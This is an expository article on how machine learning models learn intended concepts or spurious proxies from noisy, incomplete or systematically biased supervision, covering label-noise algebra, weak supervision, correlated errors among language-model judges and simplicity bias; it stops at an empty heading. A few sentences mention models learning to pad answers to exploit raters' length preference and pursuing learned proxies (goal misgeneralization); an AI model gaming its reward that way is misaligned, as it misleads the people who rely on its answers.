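# Learning intended concepts from loosely correlated supervision signals

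## What loosely correlated supervision is and why its effect is disputed

A supervision signal is whatever the training process uses to correct a machine learning model, such as a label, a caption, a comparison between two answers, a reward or a written principle. Supervision is loosely correlated when the signal tends to vary with the concept developers want to teach, but often omits or misstates it. Much of the data used to train current AI systems is loosely correlated because careful annotation is slow and expensive, while captions and automatic checks are plentiful. Researchers disagree about whether models trained on such signals will learn broad, faithful concepts or accidental patterns in the data.

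A holiday photograph posted online might show a cow on grass, with the caption "our trip to Devon". A developer who wants an image model to learn what a cow is might train it on this picture and many millions of others. The caption doesn't mention the cow, but it does name an English county with a lot of pasture, so a model that learns to connect green fields with "Devon" will match pictures to captions slightly better. This pair alone teaches the model nothing about cows. The whole collection might, depending on what the other captions mention and what else tends to appear in pictures whose captions include the word "cow".

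### The basic terms

The intended concept is the property or goal that a model's trainers want it to learn, in this case the cow. A proxy is another property that agrees with the intended concept on most or all of the training data but not everywhere. *The Lean Data Scientist* (Shani, Zarecki and Shahaf, 2022) describes a case from research on predicting gender from iris texture. Most papers reported accuracies above 80 percent, and one reported 99.5 percent, but a later study found that most of the models were detecting mascara. Mascara was an excellent proxy for gender in those photographs, but it would fail in photographs of women who weren't wearing any.

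Grass is a well-known proxy for cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on three pictures of cows. It labeled the one on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Grass is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the signal in training through an accidental correlation. The move from pasture to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Without such a shift nobody would notice the problem, because a rule that detects grass and a rule that detects cows give the same answers when cows and grass always appear together.

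"Spurious" has several meanings. In statistics, it means non-causal, so a correlation can be both spurious and useful. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so neither causes the other, but one predicts the other fairly well. Of the 287 machine learning papers they reviewed, only 12 relied on the causal definition. The largest group, 126 papers, used the term for correlations that fail on new data, and 104 used it for correlations irrelevant to the task. Others based the definition on whether a human would use the correlation, or whether it did harm. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on what the developer intended. They also point out that no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data, so saying that a model relies on a spurious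 feature means little without specifying which change matters.

When a model has very broad training, it can be harder to identify which correlations are accidental. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) focuses on cases where a model relies too heavily on a dominant correlation that may well be relevant but is not generally reliable. For example, grass is some evidence of a cow, but a model that treats it as sufficient evidence is making a mistake.

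A holistic concept, at the other end, covers the varied forms of a thing and holds across contexts, rather than resting on one cue. A holistic concept of a cow includes calves, Highland cattle, a cow seen from behind and a cow in the surf. Beery and colleagues similarly distinguish rote pattern-matching from visual concepts that carry over to new situations. But a model can miss the holistic concept without using anything spurious. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a combination of attributes defines an object, so a model that relies only on the texture of the hide uses a real property of cows but still lacks the concept.

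### Five ways for a signal to be loose

Supervision signals enter at different stages of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large general collection of data through tasks built from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part of a text or matching captions to pictures. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen for a particular task or behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model acts or answers, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. When a capable system learns a proxy for its goal in this way and keeps pursuing it in new situations, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Coupling, meaning how reliably the signal varies with the intended concept, can be loose at any of these stages, in at least five ways.

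Most captions are incomplete. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, observe that "at the game today!" is a likelier caption than one stating that 37 people are standing behind a field. They attribute this to the rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, under which people give as much information as the listener needs and leave out the obvious. In LAION, a web collection with billions of captioned images, they estimate that about 0.1 percent of captions express a spatial relation visible in the picture, such as one thing being left of another. The word "black" occurs in 3.2 percent. The omissions follow a pattern because nearly everyone finds the same things too obvious to mention. Other captions are even less informative. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*,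 the paper that introduced the image-text model CLIP, describe a public collection of 100 million photos in which many "titles" were automatic filenames and some "descriptions" were camera exposure settings. Only 15 million images had a title or description in natural English.

Human comparisons can be wrong at random, as when someone prefers the first of two answers but clicks on the second by mistake. The error is random if, given which answer is better, it doesn't depend on anything else about the question or the answers. But the same person may also favor long answers. Most of the errors then occur when the worse answer is longer, and a model trained on these comparisons can learn to pad its answers.

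An error with this kind of pattern is a systematic error, and labels made by rules contain many of them. Shani and colleagues describe a spam-filter rule that marks a message as spam if it contains a web link. The rule mislabels every legitimate newsletter that contains a link. A model that learned to detect links would match the rule's labels perfectly, and so fit them better than a model that correctly identified spam. Another labelling method treats any sentence that names both Barack and Michelle Obama as an example of the marriage relation, presumably including sentences that aren't about their marriage.

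Rewards are often rare. A system may write a program over several hundred steps and receive a single reward at the end, based on whether the program ran correctly. Even an accurate reward does not show which steps made the program succeed or fail.

Written principles are vague. An instruction to be considerate, or to do what is best for humanity, fits many different concepts, so something else has to determine which one the model acts on. The instruction contains no false label to find and correct.

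*Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single scale for comparing defects as different as missing and wrong labels, in tasks where a model tags each word of a text. The scale is based on how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the correct labelling rule. If H₀ is the uncertainty (the entropy) before the signal and H₁ is the uncertainty after it, the signal's value is √(1 − H₁/H₀), which runs from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for one that removes all uncertainty. When a share m of the labels is missing, the value is √(1 − m). When a share e of binary labels is wrong at random, H₁/H₀ becomes [−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)] / ln 2. If one label in ten is wrong, the value is about 0.73, the same as if 47 in a hundred were missing, so a wrong label does much more damage than a missing one. The calculation assumes plentiful data and errors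 spread evenly over the inputs. The paper leaves errors that depend on the input for future work, which is a large omission because most of the dispute about loose supervision concerns them.

### Incidental supervision

The computer scientist Dan Roth considers loosely correlated supervision the normal condition of learning. *Incidental Supervision* (Roth, 2017) argues that there will never be enough annotated data for every task, and that learning "should be (and is) driven by incidental signals". Incidental signals, in Roth's sense, are faint clues that exist whether or not anyone has the task in mind and happen to correlate with it.

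Roth's main example is transliteration, which means writing a name in another alphabet. To learn how to write "Hussein" in Russian, a program would ordinarily need a long list of English names with their Russian versions, and for many pairs of languages no such list exists. But news services in both languages cover the same events, for reasons unrelated to transliteration. Mentions of Hussein in the English news rise and fall at about the same times as mentions of him in the Russian news, and this similar timing is evidence that two words are the same name. Roth acknowledges that the evidence is loose, because mentions of "Iraq" may follow much the same timing as mentions of "Hussein". A second weak signal, how similar the English and Russian words sound, helps to tell the two names apart.

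Roth extends the idea to feedback, using the example of a program that learns to turn ordinary questions into database queries. Experts could write the correct query for each question, but that is expensive. Alternatively, a user who knows nothing about queries can report whether the answer was right, and the program has to learn the whole structure of the query from that one response. People seem to learn in a similar way. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2023) remark in *Indirectly Supervised Natural Language Processing* that humans do without exhaustive supervision and rely on occasional feedback and incidental signals from various sources.

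Even careful annotation can describe an image only loosely. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection in which each image carries one of a thousand category labels. The photograph shows a person proudly holding up a catch, and its label is "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet has no category for "person" or "angler", so the label describes only the fish. The holiday caption from Devon leaves out more, but the difference is one of degree.

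### Two opposed expectations

The optimistic expectation is that when a signal is varied and noisy, a model will learn the intended concept because it is the only thing the examples have in common. One photograph of a cow may come with a remark about Devon, another with an advertisement for butter, and a third with a child's name, but the animal is there nearly every time the word "cow" is. A cue that works in one part of the collection fails in another, so a model that has to do well across all of it gains by learning what the parts share. A small dataset with correct labels could be worse in this respect if every cow was photographed in the same kind of field. Radford and colleagues give a version of this argument for zero-shot use, where a model classifies images from a dataset it was not trained on. They reason that the model should not be able to exploit patterns peculiar to that dataset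 because it has never seen them, but they note in a footnote that it can still exploit accidental patterns the dataset shares with its training data.

The pessimistic expectation is that a loose signal makes a model more likely to rely on accidental features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind set aside for testing. If a rule based on grass and a rule based on the cow score the same, other factors determine which one the model learns, including the random numbers with which training starts and the simplicity of each rule. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that networks tend to use the easier of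 two equally predictive features, and a background is often easier to learn than an animal. The more facts a caption leaves out, the fewer there are that could rule out the grass rule.

Systematic errors are worse because they can put the intended concept at a disadvantage. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have rested partly on information absent from the image, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower in training. More data of the same sort does not obviously help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows appear on grassland in large datasets as they do in small ones, and Kamath and colleagues point out that collecting more captions does not change what people habitually leave out of them.

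The optimistic argument therefore depends on different captions, raters or rules making errors independently of one another, and it is unconvincing wherever they all go wrong together.

An ordinary test on held-out data cannot show whether a model has learned the intended concept. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and appear in the other two corners. A model could use shape, position or the number of white pixels and still pass a test on similar images. Moving the shapes would expose a model that relies on position, and resizing them would expose one that counts pixels. D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this sort stress tests. Some use examples from altered conditions, some change a single input and check whether the output changes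 when it should not, and some report results separately for subgroups. Separate results are useful because an average can hide failures in a small subgroup. If 95 out of 100 cows stand on grass, a model that relies on grass alone identifies those 95 but misses all five that stand elsewhere.

Evidence would favour the optimistic expectation if, as the training signal grew more varied and noisier, models improved on the cows off the grass by more than their general accuracy would predict. It would favour the pessimistic expectation if errors stayed concentrated on those cows while the ordinary score rose. The pessimistic expectation would also gain support if models that differed only in their random initialization agreed on held-out data but diverged under a stress test, because this would suggest that the signal had not determined which rule they learned.

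Loose signals are hard to compare fairly with careful labels because they usually come with far more data, and the data is more varied. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that any robustness CLIP shows might come from the size and diversity of its training set or from its use of natural language. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the photographs the same and change only their captions.

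## Why random label errors cancel and patterned ones are learned

We can work out on paper what happens when the photographs stay the same and only their labels change. Each label answers a yes/no question, such as whether the picture shows a cow, with 1 meaning yes. A hurried annotator marks a fraction *a* of the pictures without cows as cows (the false-positive rate) and misses a fraction *b* of the pictures with cows (the false-negative rate). We assume that neither rate depends on anything else in the picture.

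A picture x can then get the noisy label 1 in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and the annotator notices, which has probability (1 − b)·P(true label = 1 | x), or the true label is 0 and the annotator slips, which has probability a·P(true label = 0 | x). Adding the two and collecting terms gives

P(noisy label = 1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b)·P(true label = 1 | x).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general form in which a and b can differ between inputs.

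The factor J = 1 − a − b is the fraction of the signal that remains. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, J is 0.7, and two pictures that differ by 50 percentage points in their probability of showing a cow differ by 35 in their probability of carrying the label. As long as J is positive, the picture in any pair that is more likely to show a cow is also more likely to carry the label. At J = 0 the labels are unrelated to the pictures, and below 0 the ranking reverses. The same algebra applies to an automatic checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and rejects right ones.

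Label errors can move the cut-off between yes and no even when they preserve the ranking. A model that answers yes whenever the noisy probability exceeds one half is answering yes when the true probability exceeds (0.5 − a)/J, which is 0.43 here. The cut-off stays at one half only if a and b are equal. For ranking alone, *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that training on noisy labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones, even when the error rates are unknown. The errors still make learning harder when data is limited, because a smaller signal is harder to tell from chance. Detecting a gap that has shrunk by a factor J takes roughly 1/J² times as many examples, or about six times as many when J is 0.4.

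### Cows and camels

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90 percent of the animals stand on their typical background, cows on grass and camels on sand. The other 10 percent stand on the other animal's background. If every label is correct, a rule based on the animal matches all the labels and a rule based on the background matches 90 percent, so the animal rule is more accurate by 10 percentage points.

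In case A, someone flips 30 percent of the labels at random. The animal matches the 70 percent that are intact. The background matches a label when the background is typical and the label is intact (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), or when the background is atypical and the label is flipped (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), for a total of 66 percent. The animal still matches more labels, but its lead has fallen from 10 points to 4, which is the original lead multiplied by J (0.4).

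In case B, a program that checks the colour of the ground writes 60 percent of the labels, and careful people write the rest. The program is wrong only on the swapped animals, so 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent of all labels are wrong, and the animal matches the other 94 percent. The background matches all of the program's labels and 90 percent of the people's, or 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96 percent of all labels.

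| Labels | Wrong labels | Animal agrees | Background agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| A: random flips | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| B: some labels follow the background | 6% | 94% | 96% |

The pattern of the errors matters more here than their rate. Case B has a fifth as many wrong labels as case A, but a model that fits case B's labels as well as possible learns the background.

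A network that can use both cues at once does no better. In A, a cow on sand has the label "cow" 70 percent of the time, the same as a cow on grass, so the background doesn't help predict the label once the model has identified the animal. In B, a cow on sand has the label "camel" 60 percent of the time, so "camel" is the best guess at its label.

Only the pictures with swapped animals distinguish the two cues, and there are about 10 of them in 100 pictures. With so few, the background predicts the labels at least as well as the animal by chance in about 15 percent of datasets made as in A. With 1,000 pictures, this almost never happens. In B, the animal predicts the labels better by chance in about 17 percent of the 100-picture datasets but in under 2 percent of the 1,000-picture ones. More data therefore helps against random errors but makes a model more certain to learn patterned ones.

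A small share of patterned errors can make the background predict the labels as well as the animal does. This happens when the program writes half of the labels, at which point 5 percent are wrong. If 99 percent of the animals stood on their typical background, half a percent of wrong labels would be enough. With random flips, the animal remains the better predictor even as the share of wrong labels approaches 50 percent.

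Some patterned errors don't cause this kind of damage. Menon and colleagues study errors whose probability varies from input to input but does not depend on the true label. They prove that if this probability is below one half for every input, the best yes/no classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. Annotators can therefore make most of their mistakes on blurry pictures without changing which classifier is best. Case B has an overall error rate of only 6 percent, but it violates this limit because 60 percent of the swapped animals have the wrong label.

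Uneven errors can spoil the ranking even when every flip rate is below one half. A picture with a 0.9 probability of showing a cow and a flip rate of 0.4 gets the label "cow" 58 percent of the time, so it ranks below a picture with a probability of 0.8 and no flips. Uneven errors also harm decisions that use a cut-off other than one half. A clinic that refers every patient with more than a 10 percent risk of cancer would need to know the flip rate for each kind of patient to set the right cut-off on noisy data, as Menon and colleagues show.

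These results concern the best possible classifier, which training does not always find. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that common training methods for linear models can perform close to random guessing when labels are flipped purely at random. Networks also tend to rely on simple features, which can favour the background even in case A.

### Massive noise and billions of hashtags

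Experiments from 2017 and 2018 confirmed that large networks can learn despite many random label errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added increasing numbers of randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91 percent accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. At that ratio, about 11 labels in 101 were right, while pure guessing would get about 10 right. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was above 85 percent with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels per clean one, the right category was among the network's top five predictions 70 percent of the time.

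Rolnick and colleagues explain this by averaging during training. Each step adjusts the network using a batch of images. Within a batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches gave better results, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

Their figures also fit the 1/J² estimate. With α random labels for every clean one, the signal shrinks to 1/(1 + α) of its original size. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones and 10,000 when each came with 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 labels in all. That is a 23-fold increase in total labels, close to the estimate's prediction of about 21-fold. For the same total number of labels, clean ones always worked better.

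The experimenters also tried less uniform noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others, such as those of the digits most easily confused with the right one. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained at least slightly more common than any other. But in all of these tests, the noise depended at most on the image's class. No test gave wrong labels specifically to digits written in thick pen, which would have been the counterpart of case B.

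In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos. Users add hashtags for their own purposes, attaching some that have nothing to do with the picture and omitting others that would fit. After pretraining on 940 million of these photos and fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest network classified 85.4 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly, a record at the time. Networks trained on ImageNet alone levelled off at around 79.6 percent.

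To measure the effect of noise, Mahajan and colleagues replaced some of the hashtags with others drawn according to their overall popularity. Replacing 10 percent reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent, and replacing 25 percent reduced it by about 2 percent. But the replacements were again unrelated to the photograph. Any patterns in the users' own errors were present in every version of the data, so the experiment could not show how much those patterns reduced accuracy.

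Other results in the same work suggest that they did hurt performance. Hashtags usually name something in a photo without indicating where it is. Pretraining on them gave worse results than pretraining on ImageNet in a test of locating points on the human body (65.3 percent against 67.0), and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that it improves classification but worsens localization. On ImageNet's standard thousand categories, a vocabulary of 1,500 hashtags matched to those categories beat a general one of 17,000, but on a test with 9,000 categories the general vocabulary was ahead by about 7 percent. Concrete hashtags such as #eiffeltower were also easier to predict than loose ones such as #party.

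### Data programming

If unrelated errors cancel, we can get good labels cheaply by collecting several bad ones that are wrong for different reasons. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea into a method of weak supervision, which means training on cheap, noisy or indirect labels instead of careful annotation. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a software system of the same name.

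The user first writes labelling rules, which are short programs that take an example and return a label or abstain. *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2023) gives the example of a rule that labels a restaurant review positive if it contains the word "delicious". One of the Snorkel rules looks for claims that a chemical causes a disease. If "causes" appears between the two names, the rule returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains. Another rule looks up the pair in an existing database of chemicals and their effects.

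The next step is to estimate how accurate each rule is, without any true labels. If the rules' errors are independent, we can do this from how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules label every example and are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 90 and 80 percent rules agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of examples. The 90 and 70 percent rules agree on 66 percent, and the 80 and 70 percent rules on 62 percent.

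Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can recover the rules' accuracies. Let c be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1. For each pair of rules, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their c values, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of c for the best rule is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90 percent. A c of −0.8 fits equally well, so the method has to assume that the rules are generally better than chance. Data programming uses maximum likelihood to find the accuracies and abstention rates that make the observed pattern of votes most probable.

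The system then combines the votes on each example into a probability, giving accurate rules more weight. If the 90 percent rule votes yes and the 80 and 70 percent rules vote no, the odds of yes are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, a probability of 49 percent. A majority vote would have recorded a definite no.

Finally, the system trains an ordinary model on these probabilities. An example with a 49 percent label counts almost equally as a yes and a no, so it has little influence. The trained model can also label examples that no rule covers. None of the 33 Snorkel rules for chemicals and diseases returned a label for the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the network trained on their output correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

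Ratner and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that, under certain conditions, the error falls with the number of unlabeled examples as fast as it normally does with labeled ones. One condition is that the votes follow the assumed model, which in the simplest version means that their errors are independent. Another is that, once the votes are known, an example's other features add no information about its true label. A rule that errs mostly on beaches breaks this second condition, because the presence of a beach changes the odds that the rule's vote is right.

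The method worked reasonably well in practice. On three tasks of extracting facts from news and scientific articles, it raised the F1 score by an average of 2.34 points over a script that applied the same rules in a fixed order and kept the first label. The F1 score combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of correct items that it finds. In a user study of Snorkel, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling, and the models performed an average of 45.5 percent better than those trained on seven hours of hand labels. On four open-source text and image datasets, Snorkel models came within an average of 3.6 percent of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled datasets.

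### Rules that share a mistake

Estimating rules' accuracy from how often they agree fails when the rules make the same errors. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten rules in the Snorkel paper. Five are right 50 percent of the time but always vote the same way. The other five are right 99 percent of the time and err independently. A model that assumes all ten err independently rates the first five 100 percent accurate and the other five 50 percent. Under that assumption, the first five would always agree only if they were never wrong. The accurate rules agree with them half of the time, so they appear no better than chance.

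The same thing can happen with much better rules. Suppose three rules for the cows and camels all depend on the ground, one through its colour, one through its texture and one through the word "pasture" in the caption. They always agree, and each is right 90 percent of the time. A fourth rule uses the shape of the animal and is right 95 percent of the time. The independent model estimates the accuracy of the first three rules at 100 percent and that of the shape rule at 86 percent, which is how often the shape rule agrees with the other three. The combined label then follows the ground, because the true label was never observed and the method replaced it with whatever best explains the agreement between the rules.

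Rules often depend on one another. Ratner and colleagues saw users write several versions of the same text pattern, or draw on databases with overlapping contents. In the 2016 version of the method, users could declare that two rules were similar or that one corrected another. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) presents a way to detect such dependencies from the votes alone, and Snorkel uses it. When the Snorkel team pooled 125 rules from the user study, many of them probably redundant, modelling the dependencies gave an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's rules. But this method relies on most pairs of rules being independent. If nearly all the rules depend on the ground, it can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the truth.

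*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach. It places no restrictions on how the rules behave or depend on one another, and it reports a range for each label's probability instead of a single number.

### Weak supervision with language models

Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that, on many benchmark datasets, fine-tuning on 50 clean labels matched or beat some weak-supervision methods. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, attribute this to the simplicity of those datasets. They measured how many clean labels training on clean labels alone needs to match weak supervision followed by training on the same clean labels. On four of six older benchmarks, it needed fewer than 200. On two harder tasks, one of which sorts bank customers' questions into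 77 types, it needed more than 1,000. On a third, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, it had not caught up when the clean labels ran out at 200.

Rule quality mattered a lot. For a task on chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues changed some keywords and accounted for the distance between the two names in the text. The share of correct labels rose from 55 to 63 percent, and the number of clean labels needed to do equally well doubled from about 800 to 1,600. Sophisticated ways of combining the votes mattered less. A plain majority vote and Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates annotators' error rates from their agreement, did best. Sam and Kolter likewise found majority voting and a later version of Snorkel within two points of each other on all five of their text tasks.

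Language models now supply many of the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write the labelling programs, and *CARE* (2026) treats each model or prompt as a noisy labelling rule. This makes rules even easier to produce, but the independence assumption is harder to defend because the models learn from much the same data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of over 350 language models are. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even those from different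 companies with different designs. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, their remaining mistakes are less likely to cancel.

When models share the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on its benchmark, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent.

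Adding voters doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In survey statistics, n judgments whose errors have an average correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, 15 models are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.5. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), citing work by Balasubramanian and colleagues, notes that treating correlated models as independent can even reverse the answer. Suppose three models that always agree are right 75 percent of the time, and two independent ones are right 80 percent of the time. If the three say yes and the two say no, a method that assumes independence favours yes by 27 to 16. But the three amount to one vote, so the correct odds are 16 to 3 for no.

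Several methods from 2026 are designed to correct for this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) directly models the dependence between pairs of judges, including dependence from shared prompts. *CARE* is designed to separate the quality of an answer from other factors that sway several judges at once. *JABER* (2026) presents a system that treats both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations whenever annotators agree, and updates both as new judgments arrive.

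Another approach is to choose rules that rely on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in benchmarks for translating ordinary questions into database queries. Votes from rules in different categories had an average correlation of only 0.081, and removing a category reduced the F1 score by up to 0.04. The low correlation is encouraging but ambiguous, because accurate rules should agree fairly often just by being right. Two rules that always vote on a balanced yes/no question and err independently would have a correlation of 0.08 if each were right only 64 percent of the time.

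Some true labels are still needed to tell which of these situations applies. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. The researchers recommend using known answers to calibrate error rates separately for each pair of judge and scored model.

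## Which feature a network learns when several fit

The animal in the cow and camel pictures predicts the label 10 percentage points better than the background does when the labels are correct, and 4 points better when some are flipped at random. A network trained on those pictures may still rely on the background. Training starts from random weights and makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error slightly, rather than comparing finished rules and picking the most accurate one. If a feature takes only a few adjustments to learn, the network learns it early, which may leave little error for other features to reduce.

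*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Background colour is highly available because it fills much of the picture and needs little processing, while the outline of a cow seen from behind is less available because it needs a lot.

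### Easy features and hard ones

Two studies from 2020 tested such preferences in controlled experiments on networks that are small by current standards. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so that they could choose which of these predicted the label. They found out what a network represented by decoding, which means freezing the network and training a linear classifier to read the colour, shape or texture from the activity of its upper layers.

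In the untrained network, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The same order held after training when two features predicted the label equally well. Colour became much easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, as did shape when it was paired with texture. The other feature in the pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

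In a second experiment, the inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single layer can extract. The other half carried a hard one that depends on how bits combine and takes several layers to compute. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80 percent of the time, a five-layer network relied more on the easy one. The network could learn the hard feature, since it did so from the same number of examples (256) when the easy feature was nearly useless.

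Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had mostly seen it as a virtue because it helps explain why large networks don't just memorize their data. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. One piece is enough if negative values mean one class and positive values the other, while a feature whose classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

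One dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Every image in the first class has a zero above a car, and every image in the second has a one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these perfectly. Randomly swapping the photographs made almost no difference to their outputs, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when only the photographs distinguished the classes.

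Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, a simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time and several seven-band features each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on all of these features ignored the seven-band ones and scored about 95 percent on new examples. They scored at least 98 percent on the training examples, so they had probably memorized many of the examples on which the simple feature failed. Without the simple feature, the same networks scored 100 percent on new examples. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because each relied on the same simple feature.

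Shah and colleagues proved that a small network trained on a stylized dataset ends up using only the simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined and analyzed simplicity bias more rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). But the difference in difficulty between a digit and a photograph is unusually large, and Shah and colleagues conjectured, rather than proved, that their result extends to natural data.

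### Trading predictivity against availability

In 2023, Hermann and colleagues generated examples in which they could adjust how predictive and how available each feature was. Each example contains a core value and a shortcut value, which tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. They made a value more predictive by moving its averages for the two classes further apart, and more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the input. Even the statistically best classifier can give some weight to an imperfect shortcut, so they calculated how much that classifier would rely on it and counted only a network's reliance beyond that as bias.

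The core feature predicted the class correctly 90 percent of the time. When the shortcut was correct 85 percent of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it too much, and adding layers made the bias worse. Linear networks were nearly unbiased. Similarly, when the colours of a circle and a square in a picture indicated the class, an image network relied too heavily on the circle if it was the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than the object does, which may be part of the reason networks rely on them.

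Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate formula for comparing how sensitive a very wide network with one hidden layer is to two features. With the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's strength in the input and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80 percent of the time has 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is a little over 1.5 times as strong. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative.

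A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), adds the factors in its title to the list of influences. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the experimenters made it more predictive. Availability and predictiveness are therefore not fully independent, at least by that measure, and a systematic labelling error that favours the background may make it both more predictive and easier to learn.

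### Waterbirds

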